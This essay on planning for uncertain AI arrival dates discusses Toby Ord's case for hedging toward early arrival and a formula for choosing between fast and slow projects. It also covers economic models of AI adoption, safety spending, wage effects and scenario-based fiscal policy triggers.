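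More data may not narrow the range of likely dates. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence would reduce the uncertainty about when an Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If AI came to look further away, the probability would spread over more years.

Ord recommends hedging, which here means putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. The world is least prepared for an early arrival, so each piece of work does more good in that case, and *v*(*t*) is higher. Hedging therefore doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the probability. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety hedge much more, and Ord suspects that some have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date.

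A late arrival would happen in a very different world. By 2035 different companies might lead AI, unemployment might be high, and China might have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's best chips are made. American limits on chip exports to China could slow Chinese AI companies for a few years but also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, so the limits might help if AI arrives in 2028 and backfire if it arrives in 2035. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

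Ord therefore advises people to be wary of plans that depend on who holds power today, and of compromising their principles to please those in power. He also advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI arrived late.

### Fast and slow projects

Some of the most valuable projects, such as starting a research field or training students, take years to produce results. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because AGI seemed too close.

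Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only about a fifth.

To compare fast and slow projects, let a quick project be worth 1 whenever AI arrives. A five-year project is worth *k*, but only if AI takes longer than five years. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives sooner, the slow project is better when

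(1 − *p*) × *k* > 1, or *k* > 1 / (1 − *p*).

At Ord's 20%, the slow project needs to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the quick one, compared with about 3.3 times as much at 70%. A funder considering five slow projects, worth 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times as much as the quick alternative, should back the last four at 20% and only the last one at 70%.

The forecasts of November 2026 could justify a change of about this size. Anyone who accepts the highest forecast from Lifland and colleagues, a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, should put the chance of it arriving within five years at 70% or more. Some slow projects would still be worthwhile because, as Ord notes, a person's best option is often several times better than the next best.

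But these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That is the right assumption for someone deciding whether to slow it down, and Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. Someone deciding whether to start a PhD should also allow for the chance of a pause.

The forecasts are also for when TED-AI will arrive, which could be some time before the world changes enough to make a slow project worthless. Ord compares an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who might need between six months and 20 years to perform well in a senior job, depending on the job. However, a project meant to influence how companies build TED-AI has to produce results before TED-AI exists.

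A planner who can't decide whether the chance of early arrival is 20% or 70% should average the two probabilities. Equal weight on each gives 45%, so a slow project needs to be worth 1.8 times as much as a quick one. Averaging the multiples that 20% and 70% each imply would give 2.3 instead, and would lead the planner to reject some worthwhile slow projects.

### What the critics say

The main criticism in the comments on the Forethought essay is that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage. One commenter, who gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, accepted that the range of possible dates was wide but still thought most people should focus on the early ones. The commenter argued that a world like today's is easier to plan for, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so good work could prevent more harm. The commenter also thought that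 work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true.

Suppose the quick project is worth *L* if AI arrives within five years and *a* if it arrives later. The slow project then wins when

*k* > *a* + *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Chance of AI within five years | Value needed if quick work is always worth 1 | Value needed if quick work is worth 3 when AI is early and 1 when it is late |
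|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8 |

The leverage of early work matters more as early arrival becomes more likely. Whether quick work stays useful matters most to people who expect AI to be late. If quick work became worthless after five years, the threshold in the last column would fall by more than half when *p* is 20%, from 1.75 to 0.75, but by only an eighth when *p* is 70%, from 8 to 7. So the two sides could agree on how much leverage early work has and still choose different projects because they disagree about *p*.

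Ord accepts that early work has some of these advantages. He told Wiblin that people should specialise, with some preparing for early arrival and others for late arrival. A large group can write a long book and run an emergency project at the same time, which one person can't easily do.

Under Mowshowitz's stricter test, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on AI arriving in 2027 and has no fallback. This test is sensible for a government, which is responsible for the outcome whenever AI arrives. It would be too strict for each researcher or charity, because a useful mix of projects can include some that would fail if AI arrived on certain dates.

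Another commenter doubted that people who work on AI safety hedge as much as Ord thinks. This commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) if AI arrived soon. The commenter thought the best answer was to pause AI, and that too few people were working on ways to gain time.

Another complaint was that Ord's milestone is too vague, because AI might be able to take over the world years before or after it doubled the pace of science. Ord replied that the milestone is meant to estimate the deadline for useful work, and that people would have to guess how a more precise one related to that deadline. That is a fair reply for choosing a career, but a law that takes effect at a certain level of AI needs a milestone that people can test.

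### Choices that cannot be undone

Ord advises against waiting for certainty about the date, but waiting can still be valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and the delay will reveal something useful about its consequences.

Suppose a health service is considering an AI system that has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being harmful. A safe system would bring a benefit of 10, and a harmful one that the service could never remove would bring a loss of 50. Adopting the system now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2. If waiting a year would show whether the system is safe but reduce the benefit to 9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. If the service could instead remove a harmful system after losing only 2, adopting it now would be worth 7.6, slightly more than waiting.

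Governments face a similar choice about when to regulate AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that they may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act at all if they wait too long. It recommends that governments start building their capacity now, so that they are able to regulate later. Hiring people who understand AI, for example, is useful on almost any timeline and easy to reverse.

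### How quickly to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one but improves faster, and it has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster. The disaster would do yearly damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back to the old one.

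If there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take an average of 20 years to appear, then each year without one is a reason for optimism. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and to 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss if it cannot switch back).

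Here *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it strikes if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. At the start, the product of the first three terms is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and adoption should speed up as people become more confident. Adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

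Faster improvement leads to slower adoption partly because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the loss from being unable to switch back is worth about 193 years of initial output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and about 1,050 years if it improves by 3.8%. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

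The figures of 40 and 60 years depend too heavily on the inputs to serve as advice about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output by 4% a year, barely more than the faster growth rate. With a 6% discount rate, the loss of 1,050 years falls to about 116. Their formula also fails once growth reaches the discount rate, so it can't describe a boom of 20% a year. The speed of learning matters just as much. If a coming disaster took two years to appear on average instead of 20, full adoption in the slower-growth case would take about 12 years instead of more than 40.

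Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, a few sectors should try it early. Their model covers use across the economy, so it fits harms such as disinformation better than a loss of control inside an AI company, which could happen before other businesses adopt the technology.

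Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on each sector equal to the damage it is expected to cause others could correct this, but a single tax rate for all sectors could not change the order of adoption. Another solution is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

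The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability works well when the damage is limited and a court can establish who caused it. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

### How much to spend on safety

A government can also pay for work that makes AI less dangerous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build powerful AI and calculates what share of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction.

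US government agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up almost 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity.

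If *s* is the share of income to spend, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

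Jones's full model gives a much higher figure. It assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and gives no weight to future generations. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

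| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with different combinations of inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

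Changing the date from 20 years away to five raises yearly spending by only about two thirds, so a country doesn't need to know the date to justify spending a lot. The date matters more if it changes the size of the risk. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction when it arrives, a 20% chance of arrival within the period gives Jones's overall risk of 1%, while a 70% chance gives 3.5%, well above the highest risk in the table.

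The weakest input is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of money would remove. In the United States, 15.8% of GDP would be nearly $5 trillion a year, which safety researchers could hardly use well at short notice. Even 1% would be about $300 billion, not far below what the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025. The case for spending more than governments do now is stronger than the case for any of these percentages. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, using ordinary cost-benefit analysis that does not depend on giving great weight to future generations.

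Jones's model also assumes that a dollar is equally effective in every year, but training researchers and building institutions take time. If AI arrives in five years, much of the money could come too late to help unless some of it paid for ways to delay AI.

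## How economists plan with scenarios

A finance ministry has to set taxes and benefits for years ahead without knowing whether AI will change the economy slightly or completely. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks it should stop looking for the best single forecast. As Korinek argued in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, leading AI researchers disagree too much for a government to bet on one of them. An investor who can't tell which shares will rise buys several, and a government can likewise test its policies against several futures. Korinek proposed three:

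- Business as usual: AI automates some work, and displaced workers move to jobs that are more productive on average.
- AGI in 20 years: AI gradually becomes able to do all human work.
- AGI in five years: the same thing happens four times as fast.

The dates came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested a range of 5 to 20 years. Korinek gave each scenario a chance of more than 10% but did not give more precise probabilities. In the fastest scenario, AGI arrives at the end of 2028, which no longer looks extreme compared with the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts.

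### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how each scenario would affect output and wages. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises each year. Some work always remains for people if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, but if the brain's limits cap the complexity of those tasks, machines can eventually do them all.

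Tasks in the model are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. As long as only people can do some of the tasks, their labour is scarce and well paid. Automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer remaining tasks.

Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as

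*K* / *L* > *s* / (1 − *s*).

Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If the amount of capital is fixed, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. The table below uses their formulas and starting values.

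| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, capital fixed | Wage, capital fixed | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 119 |
| 82% | 131 | 36 | 103 |

Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If machines can suddenly do 80% of tasks, the wage falls by more than half, but it rises by a fifth if the economy has also doubled its capital.

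In the business-as-usual simulation, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, investment keeps up, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If AGI arrives in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before machines can do everything. If it arrives in five years, they collapse after about three. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both cases. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many hard tasks remain, and wages start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

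The growth rate of 18% follows almost directly from the assumption that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, the same formula would give 8%. The fall in wages is less sensitive to such assumptions, since it happens at any rate of saving once machines can do every task. Wages might not fall, however, if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests. Wages could also fall without AGI. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals or land, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage limits investment.

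### A model of the US economy to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more detailed model, which follows the US economy month by month to 2030. Charles Jones, whose work on safety spending the previous section described, is a co-author. The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, belongs to a company that sells AI. The paper gives its equations and inputs, and readers can change the main assumptions in an online version.

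The calculation starts with jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ 62% of US workers. AI affects only these cognitive occupations. Its direct effect on productivity is roughly

0.6 × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks on which people use it × saving per task.

In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, people use it on 40% of those tasks, and the saving is 0.45, measured in logarithms. Multiplying these by labour's share of national income, 0.6, gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

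The next step is to decide which tasks AI will help workers do and which it will do in their place. When AI replaces a worker, the income from the task goes to the owners of capital. The saving is the same in both cases, but wages are affected differently. Automation can also create new tasks for people, which offsets part of workers' loss.

Tasks are again complements, so if AI halves the cost of reviewing a contract, firms order only about 40% more reviews. Where a lawyer still does each review with AI's help, the reviews take about 30% fewer hours in total, and some lawyers have to find other work.

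Higher productivity and more automation also raise the demand for capital. Investment rises in response, so GDP grows by more than the direct gain in productivity. But this investment takes time, and while machines and data centres are scarce, their owners collect more of the benefit.

Finally, displaced workers look for jobs. Other occupations need more people, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, a job search outside a worker's own group of occupations is 17% as effective as one inside it. The middle scenario lowers this to 8% and the extreme one to 4%. Wages in cognitive jobs also adjust slowly, so firms lay people off instead of paying them less.

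| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
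| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Electricians, cooks and others outside the cognitive occupations together gain about as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income.

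The outcome for wages is much less certain than the table suggests. If investment responds only a third as strongly as the model assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above it. If wages adjust immediately, cognitive workers keep their jobs but earn 42% less. If wages hardly adjust, cognitive workers earn slightly more than they would without AI, but 24% of them are unemployed.

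### What the three scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. Their extreme scenario is also not an upper limit. Research in the model speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it, so even in the extreme scenario AI has raised the stock of useful ideas by just 0.6% by 2030. The model leaves out AI's ability to improve AI research, except to the extent that a user builds faster progress into the inputs, so it cannot produce an intelligence explosion. It also omits financial crises, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics.

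In the three scenarios, AI also becomes more disruptive as it becomes more capable, although this need not happen. In one variation, AI is as capable and widely used as in the middle scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks. Workers struggle to change occupation, and investment is slow. GDP rises by 7.2%, yet total wages fall, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. A government that considered only the three main scenarios would miss the possibility of having many people to help and little new income to help them with.

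Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it on 40% of the work it could do. The model calculated GDP from each person's answers, and the median result was 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the middle scenario.

This agreement only weakly supports that scenario. The respondents answered questions about AI, and the model supplied the effect on GDP. Only 3,259 of them answered every question needed, and the middle half of their outcomes ranged from a 3% gain to a 19% gain. About 30% thought AI would save no time on work suited to it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

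### Why other economists expect less

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, raising productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value or beyond what it could do reliably.

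Korinek and colleagues use the same basic formula and get the same 0.7% by 2030 in their modest scenario. In their extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it on three times as large a share of them, and each use saves 2.7 times as much. Multiplied together, these differences make the direct productivity gain 20 times as large. Economists can therefore agree on the theory, differ moderately on each input and still reach very different conclusions. Acemoglu's judgement about reliability also concerned the AI of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

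Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

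The economists' median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year, both around 2030 and around 2050. Even with rapid AI progress, they expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, down from about 62%. They were much less sure of these figures. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 after rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

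Economists who wrote down their reasons mentioned the decades businesses took to make good use of electricity and computers, as well as ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. But slow adoption can't explain the whole gap between their forecasts and those of the 2026 model. With rapid progress, the median economist expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030, not far below the 30% of tasks it handles in the extreme scenario. Yet they expected growth of about 3% a year in the late 2020s, while the extreme scenario averages nearly 7% a year from 2024 to 2030. They must also expect each use of AI to add less to output than it does in the model.

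Karger and colleagues similarly find, from the survey as a whole, that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had argued the opposite in 2025. The survey is good evidence about economists' views, but it ended before most of the progress of 2026, so some of them may now put the chance of rapid progress well above 14%.

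### Driving in fog

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek and Cunningham organised it with Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

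Acemoglu also signed, which is consistent with his low estimate. The statement only says what AI may do, and someone who expects little change can still want protection in case there is a lot. Cunningham told reporters, "We are driving in fog". According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, the statement names no specific policies, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about AI to sign.

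Official forecasts mostly describe a single future. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% growth forecast for the late 2020s with nine others, including those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve and the IMF. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. Even the highest, the White House budget office's 2.8%, is about half the growth that the substantial scenario reaches by 2030. The CBO also expects 62% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, while the median economist expects 58%.

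A budget office needs a central forecast because legislators have to compare the costs of different bills against the same starting point, but it can also publish alternative scenarios. The Federal Reserve already tests large banks against a severe recession without forecasting one, and Korinek wants governments to test taxes, benefits and financial rules against AI scenarios in the same way.

Central banks would face an unfamiliar choice in the extreme scenario. Unemployment of 12% would normally call for lower interest rates, but output would be growing by 15% a year and the return on capital would be rising. Lower rates would do little to help office workers become electricians. They might still help if frightened households had stopped spending, an effect that Korinek and colleagues leave out of their model. A central bank that had considered both causes of unemployment in advance would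 know which data could distinguish them.

### Policies for every scenario

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) recommends looking for policies that work reasonably well in all the scenarios. Economists in the survey liked training for displaced workers best, and 72% supported a plan that would give workers in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for two years. They expected it to raise the share of adults in the labour force by half a percentage point by 2030, or by one point if AI progressed rapidly.

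Some evidence suggests that such help works. Karger and colleagues cite research on US assistance for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, which shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. Those workers had other jobs to go to, as would displaced office workers in the extreme scenario for 2030. Wages outside the cognitive occupations are a third higher in that scenario, and training people for that work would be especially valuable. Training would be of little use in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where machines can eventually do every job.

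Better unemployment insurance is useful more widely, because people who lose their jobs need an income whatever the cause. The version in the survey would pay 75% of a worker's previous salary for up to 18 months. Economists expected it to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force, but 62% supported it. In the extreme scenario, paying this to the additional unemployed would cost about 3% of GDP a year if they all qualified and had earned the average wage.

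The plans for training and insurance share a weakness in that both rely on payroll taxes. Total wages in the extreme scenario are about the same as without AI, so a payroll tax would raise no extra money while three times as many people claimed benefits. Some tax systems also encourage automation by taxing wages more heavily than machines. Reducing that difference makes sense in every scenario, since a firm should replace a worker only if the machine is cheaper even without the tax advantage.

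### Paying for a larger disruption

In this invented example, a government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital at 15%. The table applies these rates to the extreme scenario and to the variation in which AI is less capable but displaced workers struggle to adjust. GDP without AI is set to 100. The last row shows the tax on capital needed to compensate cognitive workers in full if other spending stays the same.

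| | No AI | Extreme | Less capable AI, hard adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | 107.2 |
| Wages | 60 | 60.3 | 55.7 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 72.1 | 51.5 |
| Revenue at existing rates | 24 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| Cost of compensation | 0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Capital tax rate needed | 15% | 24% | 26% |

The smaller boom requires the higher tax rate because that boom brings in almost no new revenue. In both cases, the tax might discourage investment, which would lower wages. That is a reason to design the tax in advance, with rules about new investment, but not to impose it now.

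Borrowing can cover a temporary shortfall, but a government that borrows because it expects a boom is betting on one scenario. The next example starts with public debt equal to GDP and shows the debt after five years. The primary deficit is the amount by which spending, excluding interest payments, exceeds revenue.

| Growth and real interest rate | Primary deficit of 3% of GDP | Primary deficit of 8% of GDP |
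|---|---|---|
| Growth 2%, interest 3% | 120% | 146% |
| Growth 8%, interest 3% | 93% | 115% |
| Growth 8%, interest 8% | 115% | 140% |

Fast growth shrinks the debt only if interest rates stay low, and economic theory gives good reasons to expect them to rise. A government that keeps its debt low in ordinary years has more room to borrow in any of these cases.

### Policies to prepare and hold back

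Some policies would be very valuable in an extreme scenario and wasteful in a modest one. A universal basic income is the clearest example. The economists surveyed expected a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, funded by a 15% sales tax, to lower labour force participation by two percentage points by 2030. That would be a serious loss if employers still needed those workers, but it would hardly matter if wages had collapsed because machines could do most work.

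Korinek suggests starting with small basic incomes that a government can increase when necessary. Even a small payment requires a list of who is eligible, a way to reach people without bank accounts and protection against fraud. In *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Korinek recommended building this administrative capacity first. The Centre for Future Generations compares such preparation to Europe's plans for energy shortages and pandemics, which governments make without knowing whether either will happen.

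When to start building a payment system depends on how long it takes to set up. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so a system that takes two years to set up has to be started within the first year, when wages would still look normal.

### Indicators and triggers

Korinek lists four kinds of evidence that could show which scenario is unfolding: AI's performance on tests, investment in AI, its adoption by businesses, and changes in productivity and jobs. Test performance and investment give the earliest warning but are the least informative about workers. Changes in productivity and jobs are the most relevant evidence, but they appear last.

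Adoption may be the best compromise. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. Almost all the difference in their economic outcomes comes after 2027, but their adoption curves separate sooner. This table, calculated from those curves, shows the share of all tasks in the economy that AI performs or helps with.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
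|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

By January 2028, AI use is more than three times as high on the extreme path as on the modest one, a gap that a good survey could detect. The survey would have to count tasks, because the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work it does. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but most used it for only a few things.

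A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a policy will take effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. It saves months of argument in a crisis. The thresholds below are only examples, chosen with the 2030 results in mind.

| Measurement | Policy it sets off |
|---|---|
| AI performs or helps with 5% of tasks before 2028 | Finish building payment systems and publish an AI scenario beside the budget |
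| Unemployment above 4% among cognitive workers for six months while other wages rise | Longer unemployment benefits and more places on training courses |
| Labour's share of income down two points in two years, with GDP growth above 4% | Move part of the tax burden from wages to capital |
| Average wages falling while GDP grows quickly | Increase the basic income |

Each economic trigger combines two measurements to rule out an ordinary recession, when unemployment also rises but wages elsewhere weaken and growth falls. Triggers will still sometimes be wrong. Suppose a disruptive scenario has a 14% chance, and a trigger would go off 80% of the time in that scenario and 10% of the time otherwise. When it goes off, the chance that the disruption is real is 0.112 / (0.112 + 0.086), or 57%. A 57% chance is enough to justify longer unemployment benefits, which a government can later shorten,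 but not a permanent change that would be hard to reverse.

Triggered policies also need a way to end. A legislature could have each policy expire after a year unless the measurement stayed above its threshold, and let officials suspend it if the data turned out to be faulty.

### Choosing without probabilities

If one policy is best in every scenario, a government can choose it without knowing how likely each scenario is, but most choices are harder. The example below compares three plans, using invented costs that include the harm to workers and are given as a percentage of GDP.

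| Plan | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Build a payment system now, pay out later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Start full payments now | 6 | 5 | 3 |

No plan is best in every scenario. One rule that needs no probabilities is to choose the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the scenario that actually happens. The greatest regret is 9 for doing nothing, 1 for building the system and 6 for starting payments now, so by this rule the government should build the system.

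However, if the planners had left out the extreme scenario, doing nothing would have had the smallest regret, at 0.3. Including a scenario is therefore like making an unstated judgement that it is likely enough to matter. Readers also tend to supply their own probabilities, often by treating the middle scenario as the forecast or giving all three equal weight. Equal weights on the 2026 scenarios imply that AI will raise GDP by 14% by 2030, while weights of 60%, 30% and 10% imply a rise of less than 7%.

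A better approach is to ask how likely a scenario must be before it changes the decision. If the only possibilities were the modest and extreme scenarios, building the payment system would cost 0.5 in the first and save 8 in the second. It would be worthwhile if the chance of the extreme scenario, *p*, satisfied

8*p* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*),

which means a chance of at least 5.9%. People who put the chance at 10% and at 60% can then support the same plan and leave their disagreement about AI unresolved. Starting full payments now instead of building the system would need a chance of about 85%, so very few of them would support that.

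About three quarters of the economists in the survey gave rapid AI progress a chance of at least 6.7%, but many of them doubted that even rapid progress would do much damage to employment, so their forecasts of rapid progress don't settle whether to build the system. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance, and thinks it would cause a severe disruption one time in three, puts the chance of that disruption at 4.7%. That is just below the threshold, so for that economist the system would have to be slightly cheaper to be worth building. Planners need at least rough probabilities for close decisions like this one, and Korinek recommends that governments appoint teams of experts to keep revising them.
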